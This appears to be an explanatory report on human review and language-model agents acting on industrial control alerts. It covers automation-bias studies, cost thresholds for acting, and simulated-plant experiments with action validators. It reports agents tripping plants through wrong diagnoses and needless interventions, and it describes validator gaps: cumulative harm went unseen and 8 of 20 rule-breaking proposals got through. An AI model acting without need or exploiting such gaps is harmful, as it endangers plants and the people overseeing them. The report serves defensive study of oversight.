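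The water in the hypothetical tank rises 2 metres an hour when the valve is open and the pump is off. If the water is half a metre below the rim, the operator has 15 minutes before the tank overflows. A review takes ten minutes and closing the valve takes one, so she has to start within four minutes. If two other alerts are ahead in the queue, r is effectively zero. The plant then needs a high-level switch that closes the valve automatically, and the alert should go to the front of the queue in case the switch fails.

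This estimate depends on a correct level reading. At Buncefield, the stuck gauge showed no rise, so the formula would have given unlimited time. When a gauge is in doubt, the software should start from the last trusted level and assume the tank has been filling at the full inflow rate since that reading.

If a slow leak lowers a tank's level by an extra centimetre an hour, the operator can wait for a day's flow totals or send someone to look. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging the advice that language models give in industry, accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as correct answers when the evidence is weak. An agent that can only answer "real" or "harmless" has to guess in such cases.

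Skipping human review saves time but can mean that fewer attacks are contained. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compared automatic containment of attacks with a person reviewing every alert. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, while the person stopped 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automation needed only 6 reviews a day instead of 76, but 2 of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity. Automatic containment makes sense where an extra 20 minutes would decide the outcome and a wrong action would do little damage.

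### More alerts than hours

On some days, more alerts will pass the threshold than the operator has time to review. She should then start with the alerts where review prevents the most loss per minute, calculated as p × r × L divided by the minutes the review takes. Suppose she has 30 minutes and r is 1.

| Alert | Chance real | Cost of a miss | Minutes | Loss prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
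| Main pipe pressure | 0.5% | $500,000 | 20 | $2,500 | $125 |
| Filter | 30% | $2,000 | 10 | $600 | $60 |
| Pump bearing | 8% | $5,000 | 10 | $400 | $40 |
| Reservoir level | 0.05% | $500,000 | 10 | $250 | $25 |

Reviewing the pipe and the filter prevents an average loss of $3,100. If she started with the alerts most likely to be real, she would review the filter and the bearing, then the reservoir because she would have too little time left for the pipe. This would prevent an average loss of $1,250. The reservoir alert is worth reviewing at $50, but she leaves it out because her time is now worth more than that.

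The ranking method strongly affects what a small team finds. In the simulated network, a team that opened the ten highest-ranked case files each day found 46% of attacks when software combined signals from linked people and devices, but 21% with a simpler method of combining signals. More alerts also make ranking harder. When the network grew tenfold, another detection method, limited to ten false alarms a day, could find only 32% of attacks, down from 62%.

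*Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared three conventional models on 74,909 real security alerts that analysts had labelled. It sorted similar alerts into 503 groups, let each model select 32 groups, and required that at most 10% of the selected alerts be harmless. All three models met the limit, with harmless alerts making up 0%, 0.7% and 4.1% of their selections. But they selected almost entirely different groups, so a team with time to review only 32 groups would see different threats depending on which model it used.

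However, the limit covers only wasted reviews, not missed threats. About half of these alerts were real, which also makes high precision easy to achieve. The model with the perfect score did no better than chance at ranking individual alerts (AUC 0.488), though Ghifiardi and Rachman consider AUC the wrong measure for this model, partly because many alerts shared identical features. The experiment provides stronger evidence that the models choose differently than that any of them chooses well.

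If high-tier alerts regularly go unreviewed, the plant needs more reviewers or fewer false alerts. Raising the threshold until reviewers can finish the alerts in a shift would hide the shortage without fixing it.

### Checking the dismissed alerts

Somebody should also check a random sample of the alerts the model dismisses, because the plant can't learn how often the model is wrong from passed alerts alone. The review rule wouldn't justify these checks, since each one costs $50 and, if a missed fault costs $5,000, prevents an average loss of $2.50.

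When real alerts are rare, checking a sample of dismissals reveals the model's mistakes slowly. If the example plant checks one dismissal in ten, it spends about $24,000 a year and finds a wrongly dismissed alert about once every four years. If the model deteriorated and began dismissing half of all real alerts, the plant would still find a wrongly dismissed alert only about once every five months.

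Simulated faults can show sooner than random checks that a model is dismissing real faults. Engineers could insert one a week into the alert stream, marked so that staff know not to act on it but the model can't recognise it as a test. A model that dismissed half of these faults would fail a test about once every two weeks. Random checks are still necessary because real anomalies may be unlike any that the engineers think to simulate.

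The plant can also sample unevenly, for example by checking half of the dismissals that involve unfamiliar equipment settings and 5% of the rest. To estimate the total number of misses, it would count each miss found in the first group as 2 and each in the second as 20. The plant has to choose randomly within each group, or an attacker could learn which alerts nobody checks.

Another option is active learning, in which software picks the alerts whose labels would improve it the most. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) lists a 2022 method that made labels three times as useful, though only in simulation. Alerts chosen this way aren't representative, so measuring the error rate still requires a random sample.

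### What if nobody knows the costs?

Many decisions about review need only a rough estimate of what a miss will cost. In the example plant, reviewing only the passed alerts is right for any cost between about $630 and $100,000, so an engineer who estimates $5,000 could be nearly eight times too high or 20 times too low without changing the policy. Operators who never review dismissed alerts are acting as if a miss costs less than $100,000, even if they haven't estimated the cost.

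The objection is much stronger for rare disasters, because L is an average over all misses. The clean-up after the Marshall pipeline rupture cost more than $767 million. If one missed anomaly in 10,000 led to a loss of that size, it would add about $77,000 to the average cost of a miss. At a rate of one in 5,000, the increase would be about $153,000, and the operator should review every alert. No plant has enough accidents to tell these two rates apart. The chance that an alert is real is also uncertain, and an error in that figure matters just as much.

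Tiers reduce this problem but don't solve it. Engineers can usually identify which equipment could cause a disaster, even if they can't estimate how often, and can require a human to review every alert about it. They should write down their estimates of the harm from a missed fault before they see the workload, because they may be tempted to lower them when the queue gets long.

### When lives are at stake

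There is a good case for never closing an alert on the basis of a model's confidence when a miss could kill someone. If a plant counted a death as a loss of $10 million, an illustrative figure, a $50 review would be worthwhile once the chance of a death from dismissing the alert reached 0.0005%, or one in 200,000. To show that dismissals were safer than that, the plant would have to check 600,000 of them without finding a miss, which would take about 126 years at 13 a day. The plant therefore could not use its own alerts to test a model's reported confidence of 99.9995%.

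CISA and its partner agencies also warn that language models can invent plausible but false information, and say that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Misra and colleagues likewise give no overall score to advice that fails any safety check, so high marks elsewhere can't make up for the failure.

Reviewing every alert may lower r, the share of real anomalies the operator catches among the alerts she reviews, because she sees more false alerts. Suppose the model dismisses 5% of the year's 47 true alerts, and r is 90% when she reviews only the alerts the model passes but 60% when she reviews them all. She would catch about 40 true alerts with the model's filtering and 28 without it. In this example, reviewing everything catches more only if r falls by less than 5% of its value.

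A compromise is to use the agent's confidence to rank alerts but not to remove any. The operator then sees the most likely dangers first, and she can still reach the other alerts if the top tier is small and she has time reserved for the rest. Engineers can keep the top tier small by preventing false alerts, for example by fitting a second gauge and repairing sensors that drift. They also need automatic protection that works when the operator misses an alert.

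## Do human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

Review is limited by the operator's catch rate, the share of real anomalies she recognises among the alerts she checks. Nobody appears to have measured this rate for operators who review a language model's verdicts on SCADA alerts. Experiments with doctors, pilots and security analysts suggest that the rate can be far below 100% and that the system's advice can lower it.

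### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. For example, an operator might close an alert because an agent wrongly blamed it on a valve test. It also leads to errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The operator might miss a slow leak that raised no alert because she never looked at the daily flow totals.

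*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured the first kind with 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
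|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The AI was simulated and made mistakes in 30% of the later cases, so the exact figures may not apply to a real product.

Wrong advice from a language model had a similar effect in a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others,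 an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without deliberate errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

Training seems to help reviewers less with faults the system misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag). An operator can learn to question a verdict on her screen, but when the system misses a fault, there is no alert to prompt a check.

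### Trusting a system that usually works

Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. People were worse at detecting the system's failures when they also had other work, as control-room operators nearly always do. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was.

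In a later replication, twelve people each worked four half-hour sessions. The automation was 87.5% reliable throughout for six of them and alternated between 87.5% and 56.25% for the other six. Only the first group monitored the automation poorly, although the second group's was less reliable on average. The automated task was in the centre of the display, so its position could not explain the lapses. If a triage model has been right for months, reviewers may therefore be checking it least when a change in the plant makes it unreliable.

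### Missing what is rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even without automated advice. Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

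People may miss rare targets because they get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly after doing so hundreds of times, or because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

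In the example plant, 0.9% of alerts are real before triage, which is close to the rate in Wolfe's rare condition, and 7.9% are real afterwards. Triage may therefore raise the operator's catch rate as well as shorten her queue. But the size of the effect in a control room is unknown, because investigating an alert takes minutes and involves several kinds of evidence, whereas spotting an object in a picture takes seconds.

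### What a 70% catch rate would cost

Suppose the operator catches 70% of the real anomalies she reviews, as Wolfe's participants did with rare targets. With a $50 review and a $5,000 miss, the review threshold rises from 1% to

50 / (0.7 × 5,000) = 1.4%

Under the rule, fewer alerts warrant review when reviewers are worse, because each review prevents less loss. Alerts that pass triage are still worth reviewing, but the operator will miss 30% of the real anomalies among them.

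| Per year | Share kept | Anomalous minutes remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurring in the plant | | 52.6 | |
| After the detector | 90% | 47.3 | 5.3 |
| After triage | 95% | 44.9 | 2.4 |
| After review | 70% | 31.5 | 13.5 |

The plant catches only 60% of its anomalous minutes, and the operator misses more of them during review than the detector and the language model combined. Raising the operator's catch rate to 90% would catch about 9 more minutes a year, while a detector with perfect recall would add only 3.5. These figures are rounded, and a long fault may give the operator several chances to catch it.

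If each miss costs $5,000, those 9 minutes are worth about $45,000 a year, or $79 for each of the 570 reviews. If the extra time did raise the catch rate that much, the plant could double the time spent on every review and still save money.

### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

A fluent explanation might help the operator notice a mistake or persuade her to accept one. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of presenting an AI's recommendation on security alerts. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 alerts, four with each presentation.

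| What people saw | Correct verdicts | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Changed their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Short written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| What would change the AI's answer | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Confidence, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

The confidence display did worst on its own, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. People read the written reasons fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The two best presentations encouraged people to explore, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

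The study is small, and Rajhans works for a security vendor. The study had no group without AI and did not report how often the recommendations were wrong, so it can't show whether any presentation helped people catch the AI's mistakes. The third presentation also depends on an accurate account of what would change the AI's answer. When Kong and colleagues tested such accounts from GPT-4o on Modbus messages, fewer than a quarter were right.

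Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants (about 27, judging from the reported statistics) answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. They became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but the explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy further. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025), the style of explanation changed how often people agreed with the AI's predictions, two of which were wrong. People who thought the AI was accurate agreed most often when the explanation described what would have changed the prediction, the style that did well in Rajhans's test.

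The results may differ because some explanations are easier to check than others. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations often increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone. An operator given the explanation "The level is rising because MV101 is open and P101 is off" can immediately look up the level and the states of MV101 and P101. "The pattern is consistent with a hydraulic transient" sounds expert but gives her nothing specific to check.

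Showing reviewers a confidence rating can help if the rating comes from a source other than the model under review. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained serious errors inserted deliberately. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a confidence rating with a red, amber or green light, averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

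The trial tested the benchmark figure and the rating together, so either one could have produced the gain. The result also does not support showing a model's own stated confidence. The closest equivalent in a plant would be a second model's rating shown beside the first model's past record on similar alerts.

### Evidence from a simulated control room

*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a SCADA operator's work. In it, 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant through three faults, and the analysis covered 87 of the volunteers. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI aid. The aid detected faults early, described the likely consequences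 and listed recovery steps.

In two faults that affected tank pressure, people with the aid reacted and recovered faster than the third group and performed better overall. In the third fault, where the reactor could overheat during a flood of alarms, the aid made almost no measurable difference, except that people acknowledged more alarms. Amazu and colleagues compared the first two groups and found that filtering the alarms, a much simpler measure, did reduce errors during the flood.

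With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The aid is not described as a language model, and the comparisons measured whether it helped without testing whether operators would notice its mistakes. Still, its benefit was smallest in the emergency where the operators most needed help.

### When people and models do better together

The usual argument for review is that a person and a model make different mistakes, so together they should outperform either alone. That depends on how the person treats the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones. If the model is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer keeps a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones,

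accuracy after review = a × k + (1 − a) × c

Human review improves on the model alone only if the operator corrects more wrong verdicts than she overturns correct ones. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the operator corrects half of its mistakes. Those corrections raise accuracy by 5 percentage points, but if she also overturns more than about 5.6% of the model's correct verdicts, accuracy falls below 90%.

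People often reject too many of an AI's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, researchers told participants that the AI was about 76% accurate, but participants were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. If the AI was that accurate on these questions, participants must have rejected at least a third of its correct answers.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) also found little benefit from combining physicians with a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians in the trial scored a median of 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

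Later studies found larger gains under some conditions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a modest improvement in a trial where physicians received information in stages, and suggests that training or collaborative working may improve results further. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, AI most helped the medical students who were least accurate without it. Of 185 students, 65 improved and 26 got worse. Both groups felt that the AI had influenced them, so they could not reliably tell good influence from bad.

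Reviewers' accuracy depends most on the quality of the system's advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong support left people less accurate than they were without it. A plant is most likely to benefit when the model is usually right and the operator has independent information, such as the sound of a pump. Even then, overall accuracy is a poor measure of success when nearly all alerts are false.

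*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 security staff. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for detecting and analysing incidents. Over-reliance on the models was one of their main worries.

### Designing a better review

One remedy is to show the operator the raw trends before the model's verdict. For a tank alert, the screen could first show the last hour of levels, flows and valve positions and ask for a provisional judgement. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. But it can lead them to reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. The participants who did so much worse than the AI had all answered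 before seeing its advice. The extra step also takes time, so it suits alerts where a wrong dismissal would do the most harm.

Operators can also catch mistakes by checking an independent instrument. CISA recommends training staff to validate AI output against other sensors, including vibration and temperature readings, and their own senses. Indirect evidence supports this, since people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Telling operators that they are responsible may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had not been there. Putting the second gauge on the same screen and recording its reading is therefore safer than asking the operator afterwards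 whether she checked.

A second reviewer may not catch what the first one misses. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events and follow wrong directions. If two operators each caught 70% of real anomalies independently, together they would miss only 9%, but reviewers can influence each other. At Marshall, several people convinced themselves of the same harmless explanation. A second reviewer should therefore reach a verdict before hearing the first one's.

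Test alerts make real-looking faults less rare. If the example plant added one test alert a week to the alerts that pass triage, the share that looked real would rise from 7.9% to about 16%. The software would have to reveal the test after the operator recorded her verdict but before carrying out any command. The evidence for test alerts is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including pairing searchers and forcing slower answers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms, which in a plant could mean unnecessary shutdowns. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

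Test alerts are still useful for measuring the catch rate, but a precise estimate takes a long time. If the operator caught 70% of 52 tests in a year, her true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 82%.

Practice without the system is meant to preserve the skills that review depends on. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the manual skills staff need when it fails, and that staff may miss safety-related information if the AI misses it. There is little direct evidence. The physicians interviewed for *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* raised loss of skill as a possible risk, but that study only pretested its interview questions.

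In the complacency experiments, people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. A plant shouldn't make its detector worse on purpose, but it could hide the alerts from one operator for a quiet shift each month while a colleague watches them. The first operator would look for anomalies using the trends and her own water-balance calculations. Comparing her notes with the detector's log would show which problems each had missed.

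## What happens when an agent acts on an alert?

An agent might be allowed to act on an alert without waiting for a person because review takes time and operators miss some of the real faults they look at. But the agent may then start a pump or stop the plant because of a wrong diagnosis, which would do no harm as advice unless somebody followed it.

### From a log entry to a shutdown

An agent's possible actions range from harmless to very expensive. For the invented tank, with its inlet valve MV101 and outlet pump P101, they might be:

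| Action | Example | Harm if the alert is false | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Record the alert and a probable cause | Almost none | None |
| Notify | Phone a technician | A wasted trip | None |
| Change a setpoint | Lower the target level by half a metre | Less water in reserve | Hours |
| Switch equipment | Start P101 or a standby pump | Wear, or a tank that runs low | Minutes, if somebody notices |
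| Isolate a network segment | Cut the link between the PLC and the SCADA server | No display and no remote commands | Minutes to hours |
| Shut down | Stop the plant | Lost supply and a risky restart | Hours to days |

The order is only a guide, because the harm depends on the equipment. A wrong setpoint for chlorine dosing could be worse than an hour without a pump. The harm from network isolation is easy to underestimate. The PLC keeps controlling the tank, but the operator can no longer see the level or send commands. Isolation may keep an intruder out during a real attack, but it has no such benefit after a false alert.

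### When does acting pay?

Let p be the chance that the alert is real, L the loss that the fault would cause, q the chance that the action prevents that loss, and K the cost of the action, which the plant pays whether or not the alert is real. Compared with doing nothing, acting pays when

p × q × L > K, or p > K / (q × L)

Suppose a shutdown costs $200,000 and always prevents a $1 million loss when the fault is real. It pays only if the alert has more than a 20% chance of being real. In the example plant, that chance is 0.9% for an alert straight from the detector and 7.9% for one that has passed triage. If an agent shut the plant down for each of the 570 alerts that pass triage in a year, the shutdowns would cost $114 million and prevent about $45 million in losses.

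Cheaper actions have much lower thresholds. The costs below are invented, and each action is assumed to avert the same $1 million loss.

| Action | Cost | Pays above | Worth it at 0.9%? | Worth it at 7.9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the operator | $50 | 0.005% | Yes | Yes |
| Start a standby pump | $500 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| Cut production for a day | $20,000 | 2% | No | Yes |
| Shut down | $200,000 | 20% | No | No |

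More evidence can change whether a shutdown is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a strange drop on the second level sensor multiplied the odds by ten. Here it would raise the chance from 7.9% to about 46%, enough to justify a shutdown, provided the triage model hadn't already used that sensor.

The plant can usually also wait for the operator to check the alert. If 7.9% of alerts are real, waiting avoids a needless shutdown in 92% of cases and saves about $184,000 per alert on average. The expected loss from the fault is only $79,000, so waiting is better even if the delay lets all of that loss happen. For the $500 pump, waiting saves only $460 on average, so acting at once is better if the delay would cause even 0.6% of the $79,000 loss.

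This is a reason to let an agent take minor, reversible actions quickly, but only if it chooses the right ones. If the agent picks a remedy that works half the time, q is 0.5 and all the thresholds double. A wrong remedy can also make things worse. For example, if a gauge reads too low and the agent stops the outlet pump to save water, the tank may overflow. K must then include that damage, and only experiments can show how often it occurs.

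### An agent supervising a simulated chemical plant

Alhazmi, who works for the chemicals company SABIC, let language models supervise the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant without a human. Ordinary control loops ran the plant throughout. The software called the model when a new alarm sounded and every two simulated hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour episode. Each time, the model could choose one action from a fixed menu:

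- change one of nine setpoints within set limits
- switch on one of two ready-made control functions, one that corrects the mix of raw materials and one that reduces production as a limit approaches
- run one of four prepared procedures, such as cutting production by 25% or 50%
- do nothing
- order a controlled shutdown, which the study counted as a failure

The menu had no command for moving a valve directly. A validator, a program outside the language model, then checked the chosen action against fixed rules. The action had to be on the menu, within range and within the number of actions allowed per episode. It also could not be too large a step or come too soon after the last change.

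For setpoint changes and control functions, the validator also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected an action that would trip the plant when doing nothing would not, or that would bring a trip forward by more than six minutes. It also rejected an action that would leave the pressure or temperature margin further below a minimum than doing nothing would. The model could revise a rejected action once.

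The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise. In five scenarios, basic control could absorb the disturbance on its own. In another five, the reactor pressure rose under basic control until the plant tripped. The other three required a change in the product mix that basic control couldn't follow.

| Controller | Episodes within limits, of 39 | Model cost per episode |
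|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | |
| Engineered control | 39 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | $0.07 |

The agents scored perfectly largely because of the actions on the menu. The engineered control was a published strategy for this plant, and basic control was the same strategy with the two control functions switched off. An agent could therefore keep the plant within limits largely by switching them back on. A simple table of rules did as well in the dangerous episodes. It cut production when the pressure became critical, switched on the control functions when alarms persisted, and adjusted the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounded. Sonnet's better diagnoses would help a technician repair the plant, but they made no difference to whether it stayed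 within limits.

The number of episodes is also small. With 39 successes and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 7%. That figure assumes 39 independent tests, but the three runs of each scenario differed only in noise. If each scenario counts as one test, there are 13 successes, and the failure rate could be as high as about 21%.

### How the agents tripped the plant

Three of the 156 episodes supervised by a language model ended in a trip. In the one already described, Sonnet at low effort wrongly diagnosed a sticking valve, switched on the wrong control function and kept adjusting setpoints until the liquid in one vessel reached its upper limit after 11.6 hours. At high effort, Sonnet switched on the right function and cut production in stages because it predicted that the correction would disturb the vessel levels.

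GLM-5.2 caused the other two trips. In one episode, it correctly identified a problem with the raw materials and responded well, but then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed that hadn't happened. Its further corrections overfilled a vessel. In the other episode, the plant needed no intervention, but GLM-5.2 mistook a passing disturbance for several faults at once, and its actions drained a vessel until the plant tripped.

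Across the four model configurations, the agents intervened in 42 of the 60 episodes where basic control would have coped. Forty-one of these interventions did no lasting harm, and the other caused a trip. The 60 episodes are the study's closest equivalent to false alerts, though the disturbances were real. At the example plant, 526 false alerts pass triage each year. If the agent caused a trip after one in 60 of them, there would be almost nine unnecessary trips a year, costing about $1.8 million. One trip is far too few to establish such a rate, but the calculation shows why a plant with many false alerts needs an agent that can refrain from acting when no action is needed.

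The validator had approved every action that led to the three trips. It checked each action separately, so it missed harm that built up over a series of reasonable-looking steps. Its simulation also didn't include the disturbance affecting the plant, so it could predict that an action was safe when it wasn't.

Alhazmi then repeated the 39 high-effort Sonnet episodes without the simulation check, and again without any validator. The plant stayed within limits every time. He reasonably takes this as evidence that the good decisions were the model's own. But in the original high-effort run, the simulation check had rejected nothing, and the fixed rules had rejected only three proposals, all at or just past a limit. The validator had so little to stop that the experiment can't show how well it would stop a dangerous proposal. Alhazmi also kept the menu in place, so the study doesn't show how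 safe the model would be with free control of the valves.

An agent's actions also depend on what engineers tell it. At first, the summary sent to Sonnet gave the time left before each safety limit but listed product targets only as numbers beside the measurements. In one scenario the plant was supposed to change its product mix, and Sonnet did nothing in all three runs, leaving the mix 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added a line giving the gap between the mix and its target, Sonnet reduced the gap to within 0.2 points.

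Sonnet was also cautious. In the dangerous episodes, it ran one raw-material feed about 19% below the engineered controller's rate, which left a slightly larger pressure margin. A plant might accept this lower feed rate for an hour but not for a month.

### Five ways to check an action

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested the validators themselves in *OperAItor*. Their simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the liquids in a distillation column. It has eight control loops, 22 alarms and five pumps with standby spares. It also has 11 interlocks, which are automatic rules that override the controls at hard limits. Six of these interlocks stop the plant. Each of the 20 test scenarios contains one to three faults, such as failed pumps, leaks, a biased pressure sensor or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, 18 of the scenarios ended in a plant stop.

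A PCA detector monitors the plant, and the software ranks the likely faults and looks up the affected equipment. A language model then proposes up to three commands, such as changing a setpoint, reducing the feed or starting a standby pump. The model can't change the interlocks. Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of deciding whether to carry out the proposal, allowing up to four attempts per decision.

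| Validator | How it decides | If no proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the first command the plant can carry out | |
| LLM judge | Asks the same language model, in a second call, to review the proposal | No new action |
| Simulation | Runs a copy of the plant for 30 minutes and looks for recovery | Uses the best proposal if it beats doing nothing |
| Fixed checks | Tests a form that the agent fills in | No new action |
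| Fixed checks and simulation | Also rejects actions predicted to cross a limit or lose too much safety margin | No new action |

The fixed checks come from ADMITBench, the framework by Misra and colleagues. The software first checks that the form is complete, then that the cited evidence exists in a trusted log of measurements. The language model's own diagnosis doesn't count as evidence. Next, the form must name the hazard. Finally, the agent must have the authority for the action, the plant must be in a suitable operating mode, and the required steps of the procedure must be done. Changing a setpoint, for instance, requires checking that the loop is in automatic mode and that its measurement is sound. Opening the reactor's blowdown valve requires a recovery plan and evidence about the pressure.

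These checks establish whether an action follows the rules but don't predict its effects, so they can allow the wrong action. In one scenario, the drum that collects liquid from the top of the column was leaking. An agent without a validator lowered the drum's target level, so the controls drew out more liquid. The plant stopped at 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes when no agent intervened. With the simulation validator, the agent reduced the feed and raised the target temperature at the top of the column, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

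### Did the validators help?

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop when the agent made one decision per fault and decided again only after a serious new alarm or pump failure.

| Validator | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| LLM judge | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed checks | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
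| Fixed checks and simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

There were 18 stops without an agent, and between 5 and 8 when each of the first three models ran with a validator. Each of these models had 7 stops without the validator, so nearly all the improvement came from using an agent. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could easily be chance.

The effect was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. The fixed checks cut its stops from 13 to 7, while the LLM judge raised them to 15. A judge built on the same weak model may share its mistakes, accepting bad actions and rejecting good ones. When a single pump failed, Llama did nothing without a validator but started the spare within two and a half minutes with the fixed checks. Filling in the form and reading the reasons for rejection may have led it to a usable command, which would be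 a benefit separate from blocking bad actions. The configurations with fixed checks also had a language model write the plan, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

Validators mattered more when the agent could act repeatedly. In an earlier version, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted. The plant stopped in 9 scenarios without a validator, 11 with the LLM judge, and 5 with either simulation or fixed checks. More decisions give an agent more chances to upset a recovering plant, though the two versions also diagnosed faults differently.

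Most of the remaining stops came from seven scenarios with a loss of cooling or a leaking drum. For the four cooling scenarios, Vyas and Mercangöz simulated each candidate action separately and found none that would keep the plant within limits. A combination of actions might have worked. If not, the best an agent could do was call for help or shut the plant down in an orderly way.

The other 11 scenarios that stopped without an agent were easier to save. Eight of them include a failed pump with a working spare. A one-line rule that starts the spare when the main pump fails might have prevented many of these stops, but the study didn't test one. That omission is important because a rule table matched the language models in Alhazmi's dangerous episodes.

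The fixed checks also had gaps. In a separate test, a program submitted 20 proposals designed to break the rules, and the checks blocked 12 and let eight through. They caught attempts to bypass an interlock, to vent or cool the reactor without evidence, and to skip steps in a procedure. Vyas and Mercangöz also helped to write ADMITBench, with staff of the company Refiant, and the plant rules used by the checks include the 20 test cases. An independent group should repeat the comparison on unfamiliar faults.

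The researchers estimate that validated agents using the first three models saved $209,000 to $265,000 across the 20 scenarios. This estimate depends heavily on an assumed charge of $20,000 per stop, which accounts for about 90% of the $399,000 lost without an agent.

### When the simulator is the plant

The simulation validator in OperAItor used an exact copy of the plant, which started in the plant's true condition, followed the same equations and included every fault already under way. A real plant has no such copy. Its engineers have to estimate the starting condition from noisy sensors, and their model won't include a leak that nobody has found.

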